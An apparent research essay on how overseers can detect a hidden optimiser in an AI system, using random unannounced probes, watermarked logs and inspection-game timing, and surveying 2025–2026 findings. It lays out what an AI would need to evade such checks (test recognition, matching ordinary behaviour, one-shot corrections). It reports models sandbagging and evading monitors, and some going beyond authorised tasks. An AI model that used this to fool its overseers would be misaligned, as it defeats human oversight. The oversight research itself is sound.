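The comparison with pain partly supports defining optimisation by internal search, because a search, like a pain, may be present without showing in behaviour. But pain matters to the person who feels it even if it never affects anyone else, whereas overseers fear optimisation mainly for its effects. If a system were certain always to behave ordinarily, whatever the conditions, its internal search would give them little to fear.

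Putnam's story also shows why they can't assume this. One super-spartan converts to our way of life and starts to show pain normally, but reports that the pains are no more intense than before. Only the convert's reasons for hiding them have changed. An optimiser that behaves ordinarily because of its beliefs about its situation could likewise change its behaviour when those beliefs change, without acquiring a new goal.

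### Intelligence from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the disposition to act intelligently from the capacity to do so. To describe a capacity, we have to specify what the system would output given both its input and its internal states, such as its beliefs. A machine that believes acting intelligently isn't in its interest has no disposition to do so, but it still has the capacity.

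To test what a system has the capacity to do, and not just what it does under observation, an overseer would have to change what the system believes, for example by convincing it that nobody is watching. Behaviour alone can't confirm that this has worked, because a system that suspected a trick would also keep behaving ordinarily.

Block notes that an intelligent system can pretend to be stupid, but it is hard to see how a stupid one could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. Similarly, a capable optimiser can leave a ball behind a barrier, but a system that can't lift the ball can't pretend to lift it. Recovery from varied disturbances is therefore strong evidence that a system can steer, while failure to recover is only weak evidence that it can't.

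But Block then describes a machine that does seem to pretend perfectly. Programmers record every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

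Block argues that a robot could work the same way, since it can distinguish only a finite number of sequences of sensory inputs in a limited time. Such a robot could recover from every disturbance its programmers had listed. It would be part of an optimising system in Flint's sense, but it would look up responses without scoring them against an objective. So even a perfect record of recovery wouldn't prove that the robot finds its actions by searching.

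In practice, the list would be far too long. If a robot could meet 1,000 different situations at each of 20 steps, its programmers would need responses for 10^60 sequences. A real system that copes with such variety almost certainly works out at least some of its responses as it goes, or relays them from something else that does. In Block's example of relaying, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but an observer can't tell from them how well Jones plays chess. An overseer who sees skilful steering in a path may likewise find it hard to tell where the skill comes from.

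*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes. If this is correct, behaviour may reveal more than Block allows about systems that pretend to have an ability. The argument doesn't help with systems that conceal an ability, because an intelligent being that feigns stupidity is a different kind of counterexample.

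### Evidence from inside

Putnam thought we could test whether super-super-spartans feel pain. We could look for the electrical spikes that accompany pain in human brains, though a critic could object that the correlation might not hold for these beings, who may not be normal humans. Better evidence would come from what Putnam calls V-waves, imaginary brain signals that a simple scheme decodes into a person's unspoken thoughts. If the decoded thoughts included complaints of pain in coherent English, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

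The same considerations apply to AI systems. A pattern of internal activity that accompanies planning in one model might mean something else in another. An overseer could trust a method more if it recovered detailed plans from the system's internal states, and especially if those plans correctly predicted what the system did next.

Even this evidence could be misleading. Putnam then imagines a second signal, the W-waves, which decode into gloating about having fooled the scientists with the V-waves. The scientists would then have to doubt that V-waves represent these beings' thoughts. Putnam answers that before accepting a conclusion, they have to rule out only the reasonable alternatives that present knowledge suggests, not every story someone might invent. An overseer who knows little about how a system works may have many reasonable alternatives left to rule out.

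## Unannounced random disturbances as a defence

An overseer who can't find a system's plans in its internals can still test the system in ways it doesn't recognise as tests. An optimiser that can tell probes from natural disturbances gives up little by hiding, because it has to hold back only during the probes. But if the probes look exactly like natural disturbances, the robot in the valley can find its ball behind a barrier and not know whether a storm or the overseer put the barrier there.

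The robot then has to treat both kinds of barrier alike. If it lifts the ball over every barrier, an overseer watching for this will soon see it. If it never lifts the ball, it stays hidden, but the ball never reaches the bottom. It can also lift the ball over only some barriers, but then it gives up part of its goal and still risks being seen.

### Counting the probes

If an optimiser corrects one disturbance in ten, chosen at random, and a test detects half of all corrections, each disturbance the overseer introduces has a 5% chance of exposing the optimiser. Over 60 disturbances, the overseer has about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^60). To keep that chance below 10%, the optimiser could correct only about one disturbance in 285.

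Correcting less often delays the optimiser's exposure but doesn't let it achieve more. If one disturbance in 100 is a probe and each correction has a 0.5% chance of exposing the optimiser, it makes 200 corrections on average before the overseer catches it, whether it corrects every disturbance or one in ten. Probes are therefore a good defence against an optimiser that has to keep correcting, but a weak one against an optimiser that needs a single correction at a decisive moment, because that correction carries only a 0.5% risk of exposure.

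These figures assume that the test never sees a correction where there was none. Suppose it also flags 5% of the probes that a system leaves uncorrected. Over 60 probes, an honest system then has a 95% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag means almost nothing. The optimiser's flag rate is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%

and the overseer has to tell this from an honest rate of 5%. With 60 probes and an alarm at seven flags, the overseer wrongly accuses 3% of honest systems and catches only 34% of optimisers. With 350 probes and an alarm at 25 flags, the figures are about 5% and 95%.

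The table shows how many probes the overseer needs for a 95% chance of catching the optimiser, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest system.

| Disturbances corrected | No false flags | 1% false flags | 5% false flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Half | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| One in 10 | 59 | 130 | about 350 |
| One in 100 | 598 | about 5,500 | about 26,500 |

Without false flags, an optimiser that corrects a tenth as often takes about ten times as many probes to catch. With 5% false flags, an optimiser that corrects one time in 100 takes about 76 times as many probes to catch as one that corrects one time in 10, because the evidence has to exceed chance variation, as it did for slow drifts. An overseer facing a cautious optimiser may therefore gain more from reducing false flags than from adding probes.

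### What normal operation can't show

Probes take a lot of resources, so an overseer might hope to get the same information from a long record of natural disturbances. Engineers face a similar problem in system identification, where they estimate from data how a system responds to its inputs. The problem is harder in a closed loop, where a controller chooses each input based on the latest output.

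Suppose a variable x closes 5% of its distance from some target at each step without help, and a controller closes another 45%. The controller's command u is always −x:

new x = 0.95x + 0.45u + shock

Now take a second system, whose variable closes half the distance without help and doesn't respond to the command at all:

new x = 0.5x + 0 × u + shock

Because u is always −x, both systems produce the same paths. An observer who records x and u for a million steps can't tell whether the controller accounts for most of the system's behaviour or none of it.

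The observer can tell the two systems apart by adding a random amount to the command. In the first system, x then moves by 45% of the added amount, while in the second x doesn't react. Even if the additions are only a tenth of the size of the natural shocks, 10,000 steps are enough to estimate the command's effect with a standard error of 0.1, which clearly separates 0.45 from zero. The observer can then predict what x would do without the controller, as the test for the controlled variable requires.

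Such cases are common. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a system whose parameters engineers can determine in open loop but not in closed loop, and concludes that success depends on what they already know and which inputs they can excite. Feedback can also cause errors in the usual methods even when the data are sufficient. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that feedback makes the input correlate with the noise, so most standard subspace algorithms give biased estimates.

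Adding outside signals helps with both difficulties, within limits. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) gives an example of a network that becomes identifiable when external signals are added at two more nodes. For electrical loads, *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) finds that the external disturbance must be large enough relative to the internal one. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that uses an outside signal independent of the noise. Its estimates converge to the truth for linear systems under certain conditions, but a smaller bias remains for nonlinear systems. An AI agent interacting with people and software is far from linear, so an overseer should expect approximate answers at best.

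### A secret signal in the noise

The overseer also needs to know that the record of a probe is genuine. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, describe how the Stuxnet worm attacked centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators in the control room saw normal readings while the centrifuges broke apart.

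Mo and Sinopoli are credited with the first use of a random signal, or watermark, against replays of old readings. The controller adds a random component to its commands, and genuine readings show the plant's response to it. Replayed readings show the response to old random values, which don't match the current ones.

A cleverer attacker could invent new readings instead of replaying old ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a plant that follows

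new x = a × x + b × command + noise

where an attacker controls the only sensor. If the attacker knows the control rule, they also know every command, because the commands depend only on the readings they have reported. They can simulate the plant with invented noise of the right kind and report the result. Nobody who sees only the reports can detect this, so it is camouflage in the strictest sense, even though the real plant may be doing something quite different.

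In dynamic watermarking, the actuator (the device that carries out commands) adds a private random number e to each command. Everyone may know the distribution of these numbers, but only the actuator knows their values. The actuator uses the plant equation to predict each new reading from the previous reading and the command without e, then subtracts this prediction from the new reading. If the readings are genuine, the remainder is b × e plus the plant's noise. The actuator checks the variance of this remainder, then subtracts b × e and checks the variance again. The results below are for b equal to 1, with noise and private numbers that both have a variance of 1.

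| Readings | Variance of the remainder | Variance after subtracting the private signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 2 | 1 |
| Invented, with ordinary noise | 1 | 2 |
| Invented, with extra noise to pass the first check | 2 | 3 |

An attacker who also sees the true state does better, but still can't separate the private signal from the noise, since the state reveals only their sum. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the reported readings pass both checks over an unlimited time, the average power of the distortion (the square of whatever the attacker has added to the noise) must be zero. They also prove that a plant that is stable on its own must then actually perform as well as the readings indicate.

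The private signal can be much weaker than the noise. A signal with a tenth of the noise's standard deviation adds 1% to the variance, and about 1,100 readings are enough to tell a simulated record from a genuine one with a 5% chance of each kind of error. A weaker signal disturbs the plant less but takes longer to expose an attacker. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best compromise when the engineers have to learn the plant's parameters during operation.

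The guarantee assumes that the actuator is honest and keeps its random numbers secret, and that the plant is linear with known, constant parameters. The basic proof also assumes normally distributed noise. For other noise, Satchidanandan and Kumar make the private signal's effect on the plant follow the same distribution as the noise, which raises the standard deviation of the total by 41%.

An attacker can also keep falsifying readings indefinitely even if the average power of the distortion is zero. For example, adding an error of fixed size only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would falsify 1,000 readings in the first million steps, yet the average power would shrink to zero. Satchidanandan and Kumar note that in practice an attacker may behave honestly for a long time, like a "sleeper agent", or cheat in short bursts that disappear in a long average. They recommend testing a moving window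 of recent readings and never declaring a system permanently honest. In their simulation, an attacker started to falsify readings at step 4,500, and the test statistic began to climb at about that time.

*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports that engineers have tried dynamic watermarking on a laboratory process control system, a transport testbed and a real autonomous vehicle. The survey stresses that the method only detects attacks, so someone still has to decide how to respond to an alarm.

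An overseer of an AI system could use watermarking to protect the logs that probes depend on. A system that writes its own logs might correct a disturbance and then report that nothing had moved. If the overseer keeps making small random changes to the system's surroundings, invented logs won't contain their effects. But a system with a hidden goal and truthful logs would still pass, because the checks test only whether the readings are accurate.

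The overseer can also use the same small changes as probes. An optimiser that steadies a variable against natural noise will cancel the overseer's changes too, because it can observe only the sum of the two. To leave those changes uncorrected, it would have to leave the noise uncorrected as well, so it faces the robot's dilemma at every step.

### Choosing when to probe

Larger probes stand out from the noise, so their timing has to be unpredictable. Inspectors who can't be everywhere at once have the same problem. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model of a conflict in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations as well as detect them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) identifies the strategic use of limited inspections as an important part of the theory.

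Suppose an inspector can visit a plant in four months of the year, and a violation takes one month and is visible only during that month. If the inspector always comes in March, June, September and December, the operator can cheat in April without being caught. If the inspector picks four months at random, a violation in any month has a one-in-three chance of being caught. No schedule can guarantee a higher chance, because four visits over twelve months give an average of one in three, and the operator can choose a month with no more than the average.

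Randomly timed inspections can still leave the operator a safe time to cheat if the operator sees each visit. Von Stengel studies this situation in *Recursive inspection games*, where the inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting while it happens. Suppose the inspector visits in four randomly chosen months each year. The operator could wait for the fourth visit and then cheat safely in any remaining month. The fourth visit comes before December in two years out of three on average, which gives the operator at least one safe month. The inspector can prevent this by deciding each month separately, with a one-in-three chance of a visit. The number of visits then varies from year to year, but past visits give no information about future ones. An overseer with a fixed number of probes should avoid the same problem.

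The inspector can announce these odds. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who publicly commits to a random strategy can expect to do at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves. Announcing the odds can also deter cheating. If the risk of being caught is one in three, a cheater should expect a net loss when the loss from being caught is more than twice the gain from getting away with it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends such reasoning to inspections that can produce false alarms, and finds that under reasonable assumptions an announced procedure leads the other party to behave legally.

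An overseer could likewise tell an AI system that some of the disturbances it meets are probes. A hidden optimiser that expects to lose everything if exposed might then stop correcting for disturbances altogether. This would prevent the steering, but the overseer would not learn that the optimiser existed.

### Surprise visits to nuclear plants

Whether random timing helps also depends on how long the evidence lasts. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, report two conflicting results about the theft of nuclear material. Canty and Avenhaus found in 1991 that random inspections can detect a theft sooner on average than inspections at regular intervals. A year later, Sanborn found that for a wide class of strategies they can't. The earlier model assumed that the thief must fix the date of the theft before the year begins, and Sanborn dropped this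 assumption.

For example, if an inspector comes every third month, a thief who acts just after a visit has three months before the next one. If the inspector keeps the interval but chooses the starting month at random, a thief who fixed the date in advance has only two months on average. But a thief who can see the visits can act just after one and have three months again. If the inspector instead has a one-in-three chance of visiting each month, that thief still has three months on average.

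In both models, stolen material is still missing when someone takes stock, so even a predictable inspection eventually finds the theft. An optimiser that behaves well during a probe leaves no such trace of what it would otherwise have done. Predictable timing would therefore weaken probes far more than it would weaken stocktaking.

The International Atomic Energy Agency usually announces its inspections in advance. Its standard agreement with states requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week in most other cases. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) cites these periods to argue that inspections are "hardly surprising". But the agreement also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Even then it must, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in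 which to expect inspections, and try to limit the inconvenience to plant operators.

Sanborn and Lu describe trials of inspections at very short notice. At a General Electric fuel plant in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came on two hours' notice but couldn't reach their goal of verifying all the material that passed through. A trial at a Westinghouse plant in 1993 added "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator irrevocably reported the value of each item before learning whether an inspection would follow. Inspectors then made eight random visits in about six months. They still missed a small percentage of the items, which left or went into production before any visit could catch them.

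Both details matter for probes. An overseer could require an AI agent to file its account of each task before the agent can learn whether the task contained a probe, so that it can't adjust the account afterwards. The overseer also has to ensure that every kind of opportunity for hidden steering lasts long enough, or recurs often enough, for a probe to reach it. One agreed approach for centrifuge plants, which can be modified to make weapons-grade uranium, calls for 4 to 12 surprise visits a year, depending partly on how long such a modification would take.

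### Probes that give themselves away

The results so far depend on the optimiser being unable to recognise probes. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and mistakes 10% of natural disturbances for probes. If it corrects only the disturbances it believes are natural, it corrects 10% of the probes and 90% of the natural disturbances. The overseer still needs about 60 probes to catch it, as in the opening example, but the optimiser now keeps 90% of its control instead of 10%. If one disturbance in 100 is a probe, it corrects almost 1,800 natural disturbances on average before the overseer catches it, compared with 198 when it can't tell the difference.

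The total variation distance, which earlier limited what an overseer could detect, also limits this advantage:

share of natural disturbances corrected − share of probes corrected ≤ total variation distance

The distance here measures how much probes differ from natural disturbances in everything the optimiser can observe before it decides. If the distance is 0.05, an optimiser that corrects only one probe in 285 can correct at most 5.4% of natural disturbances. An overseer can therefore tolerate small imperfections in the probes, but not a telltale sign that appears in most of them.

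Severe events are especially hard to imitate. An overseer testing a delivery robot can block a street for an hour, but wouldn't flood the city. If a disturbance is worse than anything an overseer would cause on purpose, the optimiser can safely respond to it as a natural event rather than a test. The overseer could simulate a flood, but the optimiser might detect the simulation and recognise the test.

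Reuse also makes probes easier to detect. Suppose an actuator repeats the same sequence of private numbers, and this signal has a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An attacker who averages 100 repetitions reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and after 10,000 repetitions the signal is ten times larger than the remaining noise. Fresh random numbers prevent this and are easy to generate, but fresh scenarios for an AI agent take work to write. If an overseer draws each probe at random from a list of 20, a system that remembers its past tasks will have met about 19 of them after 60 probes. It might recognise them merely because natural events rarely repeat so exactly. Copies of a system that share their memories would learn the list faster.

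Overseers can also reveal a plan by accident. In 1991, advisers to the IAEA endorsed the technical basis for random inspections but listed keeping the plans confidential among the practical problems. An AI system with access to its developer's calendar or messages might learn of a planned probe, just as a plant operator might hear about an inspection from a friend at the agency.

Every probe also interferes with legitimate work. If each one delays a robot by ten minutes, 60 probes delay it by ten hours and 350 by about 58. In a hospital or a power grid, a badly chosen disturbance could do more harm than the hidden goal it was meant to reveal. Overseers therefore have a reason to make probes mild, but milder probes are less like the disturbances that matter most.

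### Choosing what to disturb

Honest delivery robots also find another way when something blocks the canal path. Suppose they get around 90% of such obstacles, while a robot with a hidden reason to reach the same place gets around all of them. If the test detects half of these corrections and never raises a false flag, it flags honest robots on 45% of probes and the other robot on 50%. The overseer would need about 1,080 probes to tell the two apart with 5% error rates, compared with five if honest robots never corrected course. The robot with the hidden reason could also skip one correction in ten and match the honest rate exactly.

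The overseer should therefore disturb variables that the assigned task gives no reason to restore. Suppose the delivery robot has access to a storage yard that it doesn't need for any delivery, and a dispatcher withdraws this access at random times. An honest robot should carry on without it. A robot that asks for the access back, or finds another way into the yard, has done something its task doesn't explain. Honest robots correct such disturbances less often, so the overseer needs fewer probes to detect an optimiser. In the table, reducing the honest rate of correction from 5% to 1% cut the number of probes from 350 to 130 for an optimiser that corrects one disturbance in ten.

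Access to the yard stays withdrawn until somebody restores it, so the robot has no passive recovery to imitate. It also helps if the disturbance is harmless and easy to reverse, since the overseer will have to repeat it many times.

An honest robot may still have an innocent reason to want its access to the yard back. It might plan to shelter there during storms, or treat any lost permission as a fault to report. The overseer can measure how often this happens with a system whose rules are fully readable, or make the task more specific. A standing instruction not to restore withdrawn permissions would leave an honest robot little reason to do so, and because it always applies, it wouldn't reveal when a probe is happening. An optimiser might also obey the instruction, but it would then have to go without access to the yard.

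The hardest part is finding a variable that matters to a goal nobody has identified. MacDermott and colleagues proved a result about intermediate variables that helps somewhat, because it lets the overseer disturb the means to a goal instead of the goal itself. Permissions, spare computing time and stored copies of a program would be useful for many goals, so they are reasonable candidates, but they are often useful for the assigned task too. The overseer should disturb only the part that exceeds what the task needs, and has to know the task well enough to judge how much that is.

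If the overseer has 100 candidate variables and only one matters to the hidden goal, it will take about 6,000 probes spread evenly over all of them to test that one 60 times. An optimiser that responds to disturbances of several variables would be easier to find, because the overseer could pool the results. Neither approach tests variables missing from the list.

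## What camouflage requires, and what AI systems have shown

The hidden optimiser of the earlier sections had whatever abilities the argument needed. To camouflage its path well, a real AI system would have to:

1. recognise when someone may be watching, because hiding all the time is expensive
2. tell an overseer's probes from natural disturbances
3. know what an ordinary system would do in its place, which is the reference distribution
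4. control its own variability closely enough to match that distribution
5. keep to its plan for a long time, and across copies if an overseer might pool their records

Cruder camouflage has fewer requirements. A system that does ordinary work until a rare opportunity comes along mainly has to recognise the opportunity, whereas one that spreads its progress thinly has to meet almost every requirement on the list.

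Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models. Much of it shows what a model can do when researchers ask it to, which doesn't establish that the model would do it without being asked.

### Recognising tests

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures it using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read transcripts and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

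The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

A hidden optimiser would need to do better than this. The table shows how often a model would mistake real use for a test if both sets of scores followed normal distributions of equal width.

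| Tests recognised | Real use mistaken for a test (AUROC 0.76) | Real use mistaken for a test (AUROC 0.89) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 44% | 19% |
| 95% | 74% | 46% |
| 99% | 91% | 72% |

To hold back in 99% of tests, even the strongest model would also have to hold back in 72% of real use. In the earlier model of slowed recovery, that could raise the average variance almost sixfold.

The measurement is also easy to distort. On transcripts of real use, the average score was 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies and 0.60 when a Gemini model had. Li and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to writing style, so the models were partly judging how a transcript was written. The models also had two advantages over a model in the middle of a task, because they saw a finished transcript and most of the questions raised the possibility of a test.

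However, models may represent the difference between testing and deployment without being prompted to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. A classifier can find a signal that has no effect on the model's behaviour, but Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering such signals changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

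Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its most capable released model, gives further figures. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had a model write a new one, while another language model imitated the software tools' responses. Separately, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through six scenarios of its own.

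| Setting | Model | Runs with voiced suspicion of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real coding work | Several | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

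The two groups of figures come from different tasks, so comparisons within each group are more reliable than comparisons between them. Still, simulations that start from real work seem to arouse much less suspicion than purpose-built scenarios.

The simulated work also allows a rough check on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73). Its advantage didn't shrink in tasks where neither model voiced any suspicion (about 57% fewer flags), so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Suspicion that Astra left out of its reasoning could still have played a part.

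*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings. In one, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they thought someone was observing them. Another found that voiced awareness of being evaluated had a limited effect on behaviour.

Evaluators still treat the problem as serious. After three days with Astra, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because its outputs so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

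### Telling probes from natural events

An overseer can probe a language model by editing its earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied whether models notice such edits. They looked for harmless questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. One example was whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards, they recorded the model's final answer and asked it whether all the earlier text was its own.

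Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. These figures understate what it can do, because it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning with the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried.

It often returned to its usual answer without detecting the inserted text. In 28% of trials with a fabricated earlier turn, and 25% with altered reasoning, it did this while claiming the inserted text as its own. A hidden optimiser that behaved like this would reveal itself, because it would correct for probes it hadn't recognised.

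Researchers can also disturb a model by adding the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, then asking whether the model detects an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes failures in which a model detected the injection only after it had begun to talk about the concept, and detection that late would expose an optimiser partway through a correction.

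This ability depends heavily on context and training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Extra training can improve detection further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a model that reached 95.5% with no false alarms, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can learn the skill reliably.

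An edited transcript or an injected concept is easy to recognise as a probe because nothing in ordinary use resembles it. A street blocked as a test is much harder to tell from one blocked by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came closer to the blocked street with simulated cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's system card reports AISI's finding that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

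In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then went beyond their authorised tasks. So a model that suspects it is being tested may act more freely because it thinks nothing is at stake, which exposes it to anyone watching.

### Knowing what is ordinary

To imitate an ordinary system, a model must be able to predict, at least roughly, what it would normally do. No one seems to have directly tested whether a model can estimate the distribution of its own ordinary paths. Wang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, because a model that could predict its own behaviour well should be able to recognise its own work.

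In one study, models were shown 17,835 transcripts of harmless coding work, agent tasks and chats, some their own and some by other models. Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding work from other models' but was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding transcripts, including most of the successful ones it had written. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work than failures, so they may have been assigning credit as well as identifying an author.

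Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting marks that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these marks as a clue, and when Wang and colleagues removed them, the results changed substantially. This is a warning for overseers who design probes, and it also suggests that models are unreliable at recognising what their own behaviour normally looks like.

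### Controlling variability

A model may be able to describe a distribution but not sample from it. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard distributions, then tested whether the numbers fitted the distribution. When a model produced all the numbers in one reply, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed for none, and the other passed only for a biased coin.

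The models' output often varied too little. When six models were asked to describe people whose heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the heights they gave had standard deviations between about 1 and 6 cm. One model was supposed to spread coats evenly over seven colours but made 96% of them green.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the patrol's pattern will attack the server it inspects least. This attack would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly even patrol, but it succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models.

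Over 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time and another about 0.1% of the time. If the reference is an even choice, the relative entropy is about 2.3 nats for a single request, more than a hundred times the 0.02-nat budget used earlier for a whole record. After ten requests, the best test's error rates would sum to less than 0.05.

The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the distributions they were supposed to produce. Training may be part of the problem. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, a small OLMo model trained for reasoning gave 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%.

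Seeing every digit it had already produced helped Gemini 2.5 Pro produce digits in roughly the right proportions. But the model then tended to avoid recent digits, so the sequence as a whole still didn't look random.

These failures don't always limit camouflage. If the reference is how models of the same kind ordinarily behave, a model can match it by behaving as usual, including choosing the digits and servers it tends to prefer. It needs fine control only to depart from those habits by a specific amount. An agent may also be able to use a random number generator, because language models can write code that calls one. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn random numbers supplied to them into a requested distribution.

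*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can keep an action close to a very low rate when instructed to, but all of them failed when they had to work out the right rate without help. A hidden optimiser would have to work out the rate itself, since nobody would tell it how much deviation its overseers could detect.

### Reasoning that reveals less

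Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which developers can monitor for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contains less information that would incriminate it, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage exercises.

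One measure of this control is whether a model can follow harmless rules about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Matching a stated rule is easier than matching a distribution, but these successive models differ greatly in how well they control their output.

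Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model is able to do so. In a few cases, Astra also tried to avoid monitoring without being told to, merely because it knew about it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI also counts cases of "oversight gaming", where a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to shape its actions in a way that undermines the test. Astra's rate was sometimes higher than its predecessor's and sometimes lower. OpenAI warns that these counts depend on another model's reading of the reasoning and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

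Much of the decline in monitorability comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, and the gap narrows when it writes longer ones. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so monitors still have reasoning to read on tasks that Astra can't do without writing it out. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

Of OpenAI's monitors, those that see only a model's actions are the closest to path-based detection. On average, they did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of the difference to flaws in the tests. Monitors with access to actions were much better at detecting sabotage than those that saw only the reasoning. But OpenAI concedes that actions alone can't show whether a poor result was deliberate, which recalls Block's point about feigned stupidity.

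### Keeping to a plan

Slow progress toward a hidden goal also takes consistency. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. On every task and frontier model they measured, variance made up a larger share of the errors as models spent longer reasoning and acting.

If this also held for hidden goals, a long-running plan would tend to break down into random behaviour. But the study measured failures in assigned tasks, where the model had no reason to coordinate its mistakes. The effect of model size also varied between experiments, so it is unclear whether larger models are steadier.

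Camouflage is also harder for several copies of a system if an overseer might pool their records. The limit on how far they can drift undetected then applies to all the copies together, so each has to know how many others there are and how far they are drifting. No experiment seems to have tested whether models can do this.

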